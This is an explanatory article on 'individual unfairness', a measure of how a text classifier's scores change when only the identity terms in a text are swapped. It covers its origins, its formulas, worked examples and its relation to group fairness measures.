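# Individual unfairness: measuring how a model's predictions change when only the identity terms change

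## What the measure asks and where it came from

Individual unfairness measures bias in text classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as "toxic" and "non-toxic". An evaluator replaces the words in a text that name one social group with words for another, runs the classifier on both versions, and records how much its output changes. The average change over many texts is the classifier's overall score. Researchers have used the measure mainly on systems that detect hate speech and abuse, often alongside measures that compare error rates between groups.

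In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on Wikipedia comments that human raters had marked as toxic or non-toxic. The network gives each text a score, which is its estimate of the probability that the text is toxic. It gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. With "Muslim" as the last word the score was 0.46, with "Jewish" 0.28 and with "Christian" 0.04. None of the five sentences is toxic, and they differ only in the last word, so that word accounts for the whole difference in score. Garg and colleagues therefore asked how a prediction would change if the text referred to a different group.

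The likely cause is an imbalance in the training data. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, had already found that early classifiers of this kind gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The classifiers were trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and the network learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

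Identity terms are words or phrases that name or signal a social group, such as "gay," "straight," pronouns like "she," and many first names. The evaluator's list of these terms, sorted by group, is the identity vocabulary. A swap replaces one group's terms with another's and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. The original text and one altered version form a swapped pair.

A website that moderates comments usually turns scores into decisions by choosing a threshold, say 0.5, and flagging every text that scores above it. At that threshold the classifier flags "Some people are gay", which is a false positive because the sentence is harmless. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a classifier wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses. Both rates depend on the threshold. At 0.5 the sentences about Muslims (0.46) and Christians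 (0.04) both pass, but at 0.4 only the one about Christians does. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, warn that the choice of threshold can drastically change the result of a bias test. Individual unfairness avoids this problem by using the scores themselves, so it counts the difference between 0.46 and 0.04 wherever the threshold lies.

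### Three ways to compare groups

Most fairness measures do not alter any text. They collect many texts about each group and compare a rate. Suppose that a classifier processes 100 comments that mention Muslims and 100 that mention Christians, with these invented results:

| | Mention Muslims | Mention Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (flagged) | 40 (36) | 20 (16) |
| Harmless comments (flagged) | 60 (12) | 80 (4) |
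| Share of all comments flagged | 48% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 92% |

Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group's comments. Here it flags 48% and 20%, a gap of 28 points. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections. A decision-maker can satisfy demographic parity while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups' true rates differ. In the table, a classifier that made no mistakes would flag 40% of one group's comments and 20% of the other's.

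Their alternative is equalized odds. Among texts with the same true label, the chance of being flagged must not depend on the group, so the groups must have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. A perfect classifier meets this standard. The classifier in the table fails on both rates. It wrongly flags harmless comments about Muslims four times as often as harmless comments about Christians, and it misses toxic comments about Christians twice as often as toxic comments about Muslims.

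Equalized odds is a yes-or-no condition, so empirical work needs a number for the size of the failure. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, take a rate for each group, measure each group's distance from the average across groups, and add the distances up:

$$\mathrm{Disp} = \sum_{g \in G} \left| \mathrm{rate}_g - \overline{\mathrm{rate}} \right|$$

They do this for accuracy, the false positive rate and the false negative rate. With two groups, the sum is the gap between them, so the table gives disparities of 8, 15 and 10 points. With three groups, the sum can exceed the largest gap between any two, so a disparity for three religions is not on the same scale as one for two genders.

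None of these numbers is enough to identify a cause. The classifier in the table may react to the word "Muslim", or it may react to discussion of war and terrorism, which may be more common in harmless comments that mention Muslims. Hardt and colleagues call measures of this type "oblivious" because they use only the true labels, the predictions and the group memberships. The same researchers prove that such measures cannot distinguish between some situations that call for different judgements of fairness. Swapping the identity term tests the first explanation directly, because the discussion of war stays the same.

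Swap measures, which compare altered versions of the same text, also tend to use a different classifier output from group measures. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language processing and fitted 22 measures into a common scheme. All six swap measures use the classifier's probabilities, while thirteen of the sixteen group measures use its final decisions. When a swap measure and a group measure disagree about a classifier, this difference alone may explain some of the disagreement.

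### From similar people to swapped words

The idea behind the swap is older than its use on text. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, had in mind cases like a credit card company that used tracking data to decide which cards to show to visitors on its website. They thought group parity an inadequate protection, because the overall percentages can match while particular people get blatantly unfair treatment. Their own principle was that a classifier should treat similar individuals similarly. In their formal version a classifier $M$ gives each person $x$ a probability distribution $M(x)$ over outcomes, and for every two people

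$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two distributions and $d$ is the distance between the two people for the task at hand. If two loan applicants are at distance 0.1, the classifier may give them approval chances of 60% and 70%, but not 60% and 80%.

The contentious part of the definition is the distance $d$. Dwork and colleagues deliberately left it unspecified, since people who are alike for a loan may not be alike for a medical diagnosis. They wanted the distance to be public and open to revision, and imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it. They conceded that justifying access to such a distance was among the hardest parts of their framework. Nobody can compute the measure until someone supplies $d$, and Hardt and colleagues cited that difficulty when they proposed equalized odds. In *Trade-offs Between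 Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, published about fifteen years after the original paper, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) still give it as the reason applied work uses individual fairness less than group fairness.

As Dwork and colleagues note, giving everyone the same outcome trivially satisfies the principle. The swap measure has the same weakness. A toxicity classifier that returns 0.5 for every text has an individual unfairness of zero but is useless, so the score means little without a measure of accuracy.

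Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compared a person with a hypothetical version of the same person, where Dwork and colleagues had compared two people. A decision is fair, on their definition, if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Take a person who belongs to group $a$ and about whom the other observed facts are $x$, and let $\hat{Y}_g$ be the prediction that this person would receive as a member of group $g$. The predictor is counterfactually fair if

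$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_a = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every outcome $y$ and every alternative group $a'$. To evaluate the right-hand side, an analyst needs a causal model, that is, a graph with equations for how each variable depends on the others. The analyst takes what is known about the person, infers the background factors that nobody observes, changes the person's group to $a'$, and recomputes everything that depends on the group.

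The last step matters most, as their example of an insurer shows. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that sets premiums by the colour of the car doesn't use race, yet it charges that group more. In the causal model, changing a driver's race changes the likely colour of the car, which changes the premium, so the rule is unfair. The unfairness comes from leaving race out. In a linear version of the example, the insurer can repair the rule by using race together with colour, because the two together reveal how aggressive the driver is.

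The approach of Kusner and colleagues depends on assumptions. They say that specifying the equations is a strong assumption, and two analysts who draw different causal graphs can reach different verdicts on the same insurer. The difficulty is worse for text, because nobody has a credible graph of how belonging to a group, or writing about one, produces each word of an online comment.

Garg and colleagues replaced the causal graph with word swaps. Their definition requires that a classifier's scores on a text and on each swapped version differ by no more than a small tolerance. This settles by stipulation Dwork and colleagues' problem of how to measure distance: two texts count as similar if they differ only in listed identity terms, and the definition does not constrain any other pair. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a very simple causal model of how text is produced,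 in which identity affects only the listed words. An advantage of swapping words is that it avoids an objection from some social scientists, who doubt that it makes sense to imagine changing a person's race while the rest of that person's life stays fixed. Garg and colleagues could answer that they change only the content of a text, not anyone's identity, and that such an edit is well defined.

But this simplification misses most of the problem in the insurance example. If only the race on the insurance form changes, a rule based on the colour of the car returns the same premium, so the insurer passes a swap test despite failing the test of Kusner and colleagues. The same problem arises in text. Garg and colleagues give the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where a faithful change of religion alters two words. A vocabulary that lists only the names of religions yields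 "Jews go to church", so the test misses a classifier that has learned to react to "temple". The word "counterfactual" is now used for both ideas. Benítez-Peña and colleagues, for example, define a person's counterfactual as someone identical in every respect except the sensitive attribute, so the colour of the car would stay the same.

The same paper's results show that the measure can miss unfairness involving terms that are not on the list. In one repair, Garg and colleagues replaced every identity term on a training list with a single placeholder, so that the classifier received the same input for all of them. The repaired classifier gave the sentences about gay, straight, Jewish and Muslim people the same score, 0.61. "Christian" was not on the list, and the sentence about Christians scored 0.16. An evaluator who used the same list would report no unfairness, but would find a gap of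 0.45 after adding "Christian". Garg and colleagues presented their measure as a starting point that reveals some of the problems, and warned that some swapped pairs, such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", should not receive the same score.

Wang and colleagues named the per-text score "individual unfairness" and reported its average over a dataset alongside disparities in accuracy and error rates. They compared the model's prediction for the original text with its mean prediction for the swapped versions, one for each other group. Their vocabulary covered race (black and white), gender (female and male) and religion (Christian, Muslim and Jewish). They excluded comments with slurs, because a slur can be legitimate evidence of toxicity, and comments that contain terms for more than one of the groups under comparison. These choices are sensible for a clean experiment, but they also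 remove much of what moderators deal with, including any comment that praises one religion to insult another.

The name "individual unfairness" is broader than what the measure covers. Dwork and colleagues meant individual fairness as a guarantee for every pair of similar people, while individual unfairness covers only the pairs that a word list can generate. The word "unfairness" is also open to question. Dixon and colleagues reserve it for effects on society and call the problem in the model "unintended bias", because the same bias can have different effects. If a website deletes every comment above a toxicity threshold, an inflated score for "gay" silences people who want to discuss being gay. If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first before publication, the same inflated score may make those people's comments appear sooner and everyone else's later.

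Still, researchers continue to swap identity terms because the test is easy to run and interpret. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) applies Garg and colleagues' measure to Dutch classifiers alongside group measures. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that changing only the identity term reversed the classification of between 0.9% and 10.5% of hateful test sentences, depending on which of four language models classified them.

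### The identity in the text and the identity of the author

Dwork, Kusner and their colleagues wrote about people subject to decisions. In text classification, the group usually belongs to whoever the text is about, who may have no connection to the person whose comment is removed. Dixon and colleagues explained that they focused on the people a comment is about because information about who wrote it is often unavailable. They narrowed bias first to worse performance on comments about some groups, and then to worse performance on comments that contain particular identity terms, of which they listed 51. Borkan and colleagues released a large public dataset with the same focus, which includes 450,000 comments labeled with the identities they refer to. Wang and colleagues later ran their experiments on data from that collection.

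*The Authors Matter* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) calls bias against the people mentioned in a text explicit, and bias against the people who write it implicit. Its example is a guest's cheerful message about an upcoming visit. A neural network rated a white American's version as positive and a nearly identical version by an African American, which included "Yup" and "goin", as negative. Neither version contains an identity term to swap.

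They then tested how a classifier comes to do this. For a task that sorts tweets into happy and sad, they built a training set with equal numbers of happy and sad tweets and equal numbers of white and black authors. White authors had four happy tweets for every sad one, and black authors had the reverse. The classifier labeled 63% of the happy tweets by black authors as sad, compared with 21% of those by white authors. The experiment shows that a classifier can pick up an author's group from style and make predictions that disadvantage the author because of it. Since Liu and colleagues built in the imbalance, it does not establish how large the effect is in systems that people use. However, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found systematic prejudice against African-American English in hate speech detection, so the concern is not confined to constructed data.

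Sometimes the author and the person mentioned are the same, as in "I am a gay man". Wang and colleagues allow for this by defining sensitive words as those that mark the group of "the speaker or target". Swapping the identity term in such a sentence changes what the author states about himself but leaves his spelling, slang and grammar as they were, so even here the score measures the model's reaction to the identity term but not to the way he writes.

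## How the score is computed

To compute individual unfairness, an evaluator needs a classifier, a collection of texts and a vocabulary of identity terms. The calculation takes a few lines, but many of the choices that affect the result are made before it, when the evaluator decides which texts to keep and how to rewrite them.

### Selecting and rewriting the texts

The evaluator first chooses which groups to compare. Wang and colleagues compared groups only within the same category, so a comment about women got a version about men but never one about Muslims. They took their word lists from earlier research on bias in language technology, and the gender lists have 222 words each. Garg and colleagues instead treated each of their 50 identity terms as its own group and swapped any term for any other, so "gay" could become "Muslim" as well as "straight".

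Wang and colleagues include a comment only if it mentions just one of the groups under comparison, so they would keep "My sister is late again" but exclude "My sister called him". Each remaining comment then has a single original group, and its rewritten version mentions only the new one. The rule probably favours short comments, because a long one has more chances to mention both men and women. Garg and colleagues deliberately used only comments of at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words), because a swap is more likely to make sense in a short text. They did not need to exclude comments that name two groups, because their swap exchanges the terms, turning "Christians outnumber Jews" into "Jews outnumber Christians".

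Wang and colleagues exclude slurs, which also makes swapping easier because a slur often has no exact counterpart for another group. They then draw the same number of the remaining comments for each group. Their test for race, for example, uses 4,000 comments, half about black people and half about white people. Equal numbers matter because the score can depend heavily on which group the original text mentions, as the worked example below shows.

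The evaluator now writes one version of each comment for every other group. A comment about women yields one new version, and a comment about Jews yields two, one about Christians and one about Muslims. The names of religions are easy to exchange, but pronouns are harder because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his". Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SENSEI*, trained classifiers to predict people's occupations from online biographies and tested them by changing the gender in each biography, exchanging "his" with "her" and "him" with "hers". That rule turns "We hired him" into "We hired hers", so if the classifier's output changes, the bad grammar may be part of the reason. Words with several meanings cause a similar problem. A program that replaces "black" with "white" will also change "a black car" to "a white car", even though the phrase doesn't refer to race.

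A group usually has more than one term, so the evaluator must also decide which to insert. Czarnowska and colleagues allow several per group, such as "Anna", "Mary" and "Liz" for women, and create a version of the sentence with each. This makes it easier to tell whether the model's predictions change for women's names in general or only for "Liz".

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, studied how classifiers react to the names of controversial public figures. They took 1,000 comments containing "he", "she" or a similar pronoun from each of four online sources and replaced the pronoun with each name in turn. They did not search for comments that already contained the names, because that sample would have reflected the names' cultural associations.

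### The formula

Let $G$ be the set of groups, $g$ the group that the original text $x$ mentions, and $x^{(g')}$ the version about another group $g'$. The classifier predicts a class for the original, say "toxic". Then $f$ stands for the probability of that class, both for the original and for every version. Wang and colleagues define individual unfairness (IU) as

$$\mathrm{IU}(x) = \left| f(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1} \sum_{g' \neq g} f\big(x^{(g')}\big) \right|$$

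To compute individual unfairness (IU), the evaluator averages the probabilities for the swapped versions and measures how far the original's probability is from that average. If a comment about women has a toxicity probability of 0.70 and the version about men has 0.40, the IU is 0.30. The classifier labels the second version non-toxic, but the evaluator still uses its probability of being toxic. A model's average IU is the mean of these values over all the original texts.

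With two classes, $f$ can refer to either one, because any rise in the probability of "toxic" is an equal fall in the probability of "non-toxic". The choice matters when there are more classes. Suppose a classifier assigns a man's biography a probability of 0.5 for "surgeon", 0.1 for "nurse" and 0.4 for "teacher", and assigns the female version 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The IU is zero because the probability of the predicted class, "surgeon", is the same for both versions, even though the probability of "nurse" has tripled.

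Garg and colleagues' measure, the swap gap, uses the same ingredients:

$$\mathrm{gap}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|-1} \sum_{g' \neq g} \left| f(x) - f\big(x^{(g')}\big) \right|$$

The two formulas differ only in the position of the absolute value. For IU, the evaluator averages the versions and then takes one absolute difference. For the swap gap, the evaluator takes the absolute difference for each version and then averages these differences.

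This means that IU can never be larger than the swap gap. Write $d_1, \dots, d_m$ for the differences between the original and each of its $m$ versions. IU is the absolute value of their mean, the swap gap is the mean of their absolute values, and by the triangle inequality

$$\left| \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j \right| \le \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} |d_j|$$

The two sides are equal when no two differences have opposite signs, which happens when the original has the highest or lowest score of the set. Otherwise, the positive and negative differences partly cancel in IU. With two groups there is only one difference, so IU and the swap gap are equal. Wang and colleagues' results for race and gender are therefore also swap gaps. Only their results for religion, which has three groups, could have been different under the swap gap formula.

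### A worked example

Garg and colleagues tested five sentences, "Some people are gay" and four variants, which show how much the changes in prediction can cancel out. In the table, each of the five terms is its own group, and each sentence serves in turn as the original.

| Original | Toxicity score | Mean of the other four | IU | Swap gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.98 | 0.200 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
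| straight | 0.02 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| Jewish | 0.28 | 0.375 | 0.095 | 0.345 |
| Muslim | 0.46 | 0.330 | 0.130 | 0.390 |
| Christian | 0.04 | 0.435 | 0.395 | 0.405 |
| **Average** | | | **0.364** | **0.468** |

For "Jewish", the other four scores are 0.98, 0.02, 0.46 and 0.04. Their mean is 1.50 / 4 = 0.375, so

$$\mathrm{IU} = |0.28 - 0.375| = 0.095$$

The four separate differences are 0.70, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.24, so

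$$\mathrm{gap} = \frac{0.70 + 0.26 + 0.18 + 0.24}{4} = \frac{1.38}{4} = 0.345$$

The classifier gives the "Jewish" sentence a much lower score than the "gay" one and a much higher score than the "straight" and "Christian" ones. These differences have opposite signs, so they mostly cancel when the evaluator averages them. For "gay", the other scores have a mean of 0.80 / 4 = 0.20, which gives an IU of 0.78. The separate differences are 0.96, 0.70, 0.52 and 0.94, and their mean is also 0.78, because "gay" has the highest score and every difference therefore has the same sign.

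Wang and colleagues would not put sexual orientation and religion in one comparison. If the evaluator keeps only the three religions, the "Jewish" sentence has an IU of |0.28 − 0.25| = 0.03 and a swap gap of (0.18 + 0.24) / 2 = 0.21. The classifier's scores have not changed, but the IU has fallen by two thirds because the set of terms is smaller. The "Muslim" and "Christian" sentences, which have the highest and lowest scores of the three, have IUs of 0.30 and 0.33, equal to their swap gaps.

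A low IU can therefore mean either that the model ignores the identity term or that it reacts strongly to the terms and happens to place this group in the middle. If a model consistently scores texts about Jews between those about Christians and those about Muslims, its IU for comments about Jews will tend to be low even though the model is far from neutral. An evaluator who uses IU to find the most biased predictions will tend to miss those comments.

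IU measures whether a text's score differs from the average score of its alternatives, and someone who writes about Jews may reasonably care about that. But it doesn't fit Garg and colleagues' definition of fairness, which requires the original's score to be within a small tolerance of every version's score. For the "Jewish" sentence, the largest single difference is 0.70, so this classifier fails at a tolerance of 0.1, although its IU of 0.095 would pass.

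Averages over a dataset suffer less from cancellation. If an evaluator scores each sentence in a set with all $k$ groups, counting each version once as the original, the average swap gap equals the mean difference over all pairs of groups and is at most $2(k-1)/k$ times the average IU. This bound holds because two scores can differ by no more than the sum of their distances from the overall mean $\bar{f}$, and the IU of a version with score $f_i$ equals $\frac{k}{k-1}|f_i - \bar{f}|$. With three groups, the average swap gap is therefore at most a third larger than the average IU. For the three religions here, the average IU is 0.22 and the average swap gap is 0.28. Real comments don't satisfy the condition, because each one counts as an original for only one group. A dataset containing only comments about the group with the middle score could have an average IU near zero and a large swap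 gap. Wang and colleagues avoid that extreme case by drawing equal numbers of comments from each group.

### Other summaries of the same scores

Researchers have used several other formulas to turn a set of scores into one number. Applied to the same five sentences, they give very different results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average IU | 0.364 |
| Average swap gap | 0.468 |
| Standard deviation | 0.352 |
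| Range | 0.96 |
| Average logit gap | 3.72 |
| Flip rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 40% |
| Flip rate at a threshold of 0.4 | 60% |
| Prediction consistency at a threshold of 0.5 | 0% |

The range is the highest score minus the lowest. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that a toxicity classifier gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69, with Katy Perry and Taylor Swift in between, so the range for this sentence is 0.21. The range is good for finding the worst case because differences cannot cancel out. However, it leaves out the scores between the extremes, and it can widen but never narrow as the evaluator adds names, so a range over fifty names is not comparable with a range over five. The standard deviation, which the same researchers also report, uses all the scores and depends less on the number of names.

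None of these measures shows which group the model favours. The IU is 0.78 for "gay" and 0.42 for "straight", but the classifier scores one sentence far above the average alternative and the other far below it. Czarnowska and colleagues found that only two of the 15 measures they tested keep the sign of the difference, and they recommend including at least one that does. Prabhakaran and colleagues use a signed measure. For each name, they subtract the score of the original comment from the score of the version with that name, and average the result over all comments. Some names raised the toxicity scores of Reddit comments by more than 0.03 on average, while others lowered them by almost 0.02. Opposite changes cancel out in a signed average, so a name that raises the scores of half the comments and lowers the rest by the same amount gets a zero.

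The logit gap is the swap gap computed on a different scale. A neural network of this kind first produces an unbounded number, the logit, and then squeezes it into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. The two are related by

$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and the logits of 0.98 and 0.02 are about 3.9 and −3.9. The logit scale stretches differences between probabilities near 0 and 1. "Straight" and "Christian" differ by only 0.02 in probability but by 0.71 in logits, because the odds of being toxic roughly double from one to the other. Between 0.46 and 0.48, the same difference in probability is only 0.08 in logits. The logit gap is therefore sensitive to changes among texts that the model scores as almost certainly harmless, while the ordinary swap gap barely reflects them. These changes may not matter if no threshold lies near them. Garg and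 colleagues measured bias with probabilities but used logits in training, where they penalized the network for giving different logits to a comment and a randomly chosen swapped version of it.

### Counting decisions instead of scores

The flip rate is the share of swapped pairs on which the classifier's decision changes. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags only the "gay" sentence. The five sentences form ten pairs, and the decision changes in the four pairs that include "gay", so the flip rate is 40%. At 0.4, the classifier also flags the "Muslim" sentence. Each of the two flagged sentences forms a pair with each of the three unflagged ones, so the decision changes in six pairs and the flip rate is 60%. At 0.99, the classifier flags nothing and the flip rate is zero.

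A decision flips exactly when the threshold falls between the two scores. This gives the swap gap a concrete meaning. If someone picked the threshold at random between 0 and 1, the chance that it would fall between two scores is the distance between them. The average swap gap therefore equals the flip rate averaged over all possible thresholds. For the five sentences, the flip rate is 40% for thresholds from 0.02 to 0.04, 60% from 0.04 to 0.46, 40% from 0.46 to 0.98, and zero elsewhere:

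$$0.4 \times 0.02 + 0.6 \times 0.42 + 0.4 \times 0.52 = 0.468$$

If a website has already chosen a threshold, the flip rate at that threshold is more relevant than the average over all thresholds. The swap gap is safer for a developer whose customers will set their own thresholds. Czarnowska and colleagues advise using at least one measure based on probabilities and one based on decisions.

Correspondence studies, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications, usually measure a net difference in callback rates, not a flip rate. In the best-known example, Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly gave résumés white-sounding or African-American-sounding names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Yurochkin and Sun write this result as the probability that a decision changes when the name does, which is a flip rate. But if swapping the names on 100 résumés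 turned ten rejections into callbacks and ten callbacks into rejections, the callback rate would stay the same while the flip rate would be 20%. Random assignment shows the net effect, but an evaluator who can run a classifier on both versions of every text can count the flips in each direction.

Prediction consistency is stricter than the flip rate. Yurochkin and Sun define it as the share of texts for which the decision is the same on all versions, including the original. In their test on toxic comments, each text had 50 versions, and a different decision on just one made the text inconsistent. The five sentences have a consistency of zero at a threshold of 0.5, because the "gay" version always gets a different decision from the rest. The measure suits an evaluator who wants no group to be an exception, but it does not distinguish a text with one differing version from a text with twenty-five.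 It also tends to fall as the number of versions grows. An ordinary classifier was consistent on 62% of the comments, with 50 versions each, and another was consistent on 94% of the biographies, with only two. Yurochkin and Sun point out that consistency is easier to achieve when there is only one kind of swap.

The choice of denominator can matter as much as the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues compare the comments that a classifier flags before and after a swap. They divide the number flagged exactly once by the number flagged at least once. Suppose a classifier flags 50 of 1,000 comments before the swap and 50 after it, with 40 in common. Twenty decisions have changed, so the flip rate is 2%. Prabhakaran and colleagues' measure gives 20 / 60, or 33%, because it leaves out the 940 comments that the classifier never flags. Their own results ranged from roughly 10% to 40%, depending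 on the threshold. Those are percentages of the comments flagged at least once, not of all comments.

### Reading a probability from a language model

All the score-based measures need a probability. A classifier, such as a BERT language model trained further on labeled examples, produces one probability for each class, and these add up to 1. A chatbot-style language model instead gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text, so the evaluator has to build a classifier from those token probabilities.

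Wang and colleagues give the model a description of toxicity and the comment, ask whether the comment contains toxicity, and end the prompt with a request to answer Yes or No. The next token should then be the answer. A common way to turn this into a score is to look up the probabilities of the two answer tokens and divide:

$$f_{\text{toxic}}(x) = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

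The division is necessary because the model also gives some probability to other tokens, such as "yes" without a capital or the first word of an explanation. Suppose the model gives Yes 0.54 and No 0.36 for the original comment, and 0.40 each for the swapped version. After division, the toxicity scores are 0.60 and 0.50, a difference of 0.10. Without division, the probability of Yes falls by 0.14 and that of No rises by 0.04, so the result depends on which answer the evaluator tracks. Part of the change in these undivided probabilities comes from how likely the model is to answer in the requested format, which has nothing to do with toxicity.

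The method works only if the model answers immediately. Many current models first write out a chain of reasoning, which has often settled the answer by the time they reach it. The probability of Yes is then close to 0 or 1, and it reflects only that chain of reasoning, which might have gone differently. Wang and colleagues left out such models for another reason. They wanted to trace predictions back to words in the comment, and found that these models' predictions depended mostly on the reasoning. To include them, an evaluator can run each prompt many times and use the share of Yes answers as the score, but this takes much more computation and adds some random variation between runs.

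### Why published values are hard to compare

Papers may report similar measures on different scales. Wang and colleagues use percentage points, so their average IU of 3.17 for a BERT classifier on race means a shift of 0.0317 in probability. Garg and colleagues report an average swap gap of 0.140 for their original network on harmless comments, which is 14 percentage points. Comparing 3.17 with 0.140 without converting the units would rank the two classifiers in the wrong order, since the BERT classifier has the smaller average shift.

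Converting the units alone does not make the comparison fair. The formulas agree when there are two groups, but Wang and colleagues swapped terms for black and white people in comments of ordinary length, while Garg and colleagues swapped 35 terms of all kinds in comments of at most ten tokens. The choice of texts alone can change the result considerably. The same network from Garg and colleagues had a gap of 0.241 on toxic comments. They report toxic comments separately because these are more likely to produce asymmetric pairs, in which the two texts should get different scores.

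Like the units, the names of the measures are unreliable, because papers use the same name for different calculations. Garg and colleagues called their approach "counterfactual token fairness", or CTF. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, use the name for a sum of absolute differences in logits and report values as high as 2.24, whereas a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. Yurochkin and Sun's "CTF score" is a standard deviation of probabilities for toxic comments, but for biographies it is the squared distance between two lists of 28 probabilities, one for each occupation. Their ordinary classifiers scored 0.072 on the comments and 0.028 on the biographies. The lower score doesn't show that the occupation classifier was less biased, because squaring shrinks small differences.

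Differences in scale can exaggerate a contrast even within one paper. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier with scores from 0 to 1 and a sentiment classifier with scores from −1 to +1. On Facebook comments about politicians, the average range was 0.107 for toxicity and 0.360 for sentiment, and they concluded that the sentiment classifier was much more sensitive to names. But the sentiment scale is twice as wide. Halving the sentiment range to match the toxicity scale gives 0.18, which is still larger than the toxicity range, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of 3.4.

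## Theory: what equal treatment of swapped texts implies for groups

A classifier can give both texts in every swapped pair the same score and still flag comments about Muslims more often than comments about Christians, because people write different things about the two groups. Conversely, two groups can have equal average scores even though swapping the identity term changes the score of every text. A low average IU therefore guarantees small group disparities only under certain conditions on the rest of the text, and most of the theory consists of attempts to state those conditions.

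### Splitting a group gap

Take a set of texts about group $a$ and another about group $b$, with mean scores $\bar f_a$ and $\bar f_b$. Let $\bar f_{a \to b}$ be the mean score of the texts about $a$ after an evaluator has swapped their identity terms for those of $b$. Adding and subtracting this third mean gives

$$\bar f_a - \bar f_b = \left(\bar f_a - \bar f_{a \to b}\right) + \left(\bar f_{a \to b} - \bar f_b\right)$$

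The first bracket is the mean effect of the swap. The second bracket is the context difference. It compares two sets of texts that both mention $b$, so this part of the gap comes from the other words.

Suppose texts about $a$ have a mean score of 0.30, which falls to 0.28 after the swap, and texts about $b$ have a mean of 0.18. Of the 0.12 gap, 0.02 comes from the identity term and 0.10 from the context. If the classifier scored the texts about $a$ as though they were about $b$, five sixths of the gap would remain.

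The split can depend on the direction of the swap. Suppose the figure for the texts about $b$ rises from 0.18 to 0.26 when the evaluator makes them about $a$. Measured this way, the term contributes 0.08 and the context only 0.04. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the classifier reacts more strongly to the term in the kind of text that people write about $b$. An evaluator who swaps in only one direction will miss this.

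With two groups, the IU of a text is the size of its swap effect, so the mean swap effect can never be larger than the average IU, but it can be much smaller. For example, a classifier might score comments about women's driving 0.2 higher than the same comments about men, and comments about women's childcare 0.2 lower. If half of the comments about women concern driving and half childcare, the swap effects of +0.2 and −0.2 cancel and the first bracket is zero. A group comparison would then not detect the classifier's reaction to gender, even though the average IU is 0.2.

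The same arithmetic works for error rates if the evaluator counts flags instead of averaging scores. In the invented example from the first section, the classifier wrongly flagged 12 of 60 harmless comments about Muslims (20%) and 4 of 80 about Christians (5%). If it flagged 9 of the 60 (15%) after a swap to Christian terms, the identity term would account for 5 points of the 15-point gap and the context for the other 10. This assumes that a harmless comment stays harmless after the swap, which isn't true for asymmetric pairs.

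Accuracy is less closely linked to the swap effect than either error rate is. A term that raises every score produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. If it adds six false positives and removes six false negatives, accuracy doesn't change. A model can therefore have a high average IU and large disparities in both error rates but no disparity in accuracy.

### The linear case

The split is simplest when a score is a weighted sum of features. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes auditing a hiring system by resetting each applicant's protected features, such as sex and race, to a common baseline and recording the change $\Delta$ in the score. If feature $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $P$ is the set of protected features, the difference between the two groups' mean changes is

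$$\bar\Delta_{\text{priv}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{dis}} = \sum_{j \in P} w_j \left(\bar x_j^{\text{priv}} - \bar x_j^{\text{dis}}\right)$$

where "priv" and "dis" are the privileged and disadvantaged groups. This is exactly the protected features' share of the gap in mean scores. The remaining features, such as education, contribute the rest. Each feature adds the same amount whatever the others are, so the direction of the swap makes no difference.

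A text classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each word behaves in the same way. Replacing one identity term with another changes the total by the same amount in every text, so the effects cannot cancel. In a neural network, a word's effect depends on its neighbours, which makes both cancellation and the difference between directions possible.

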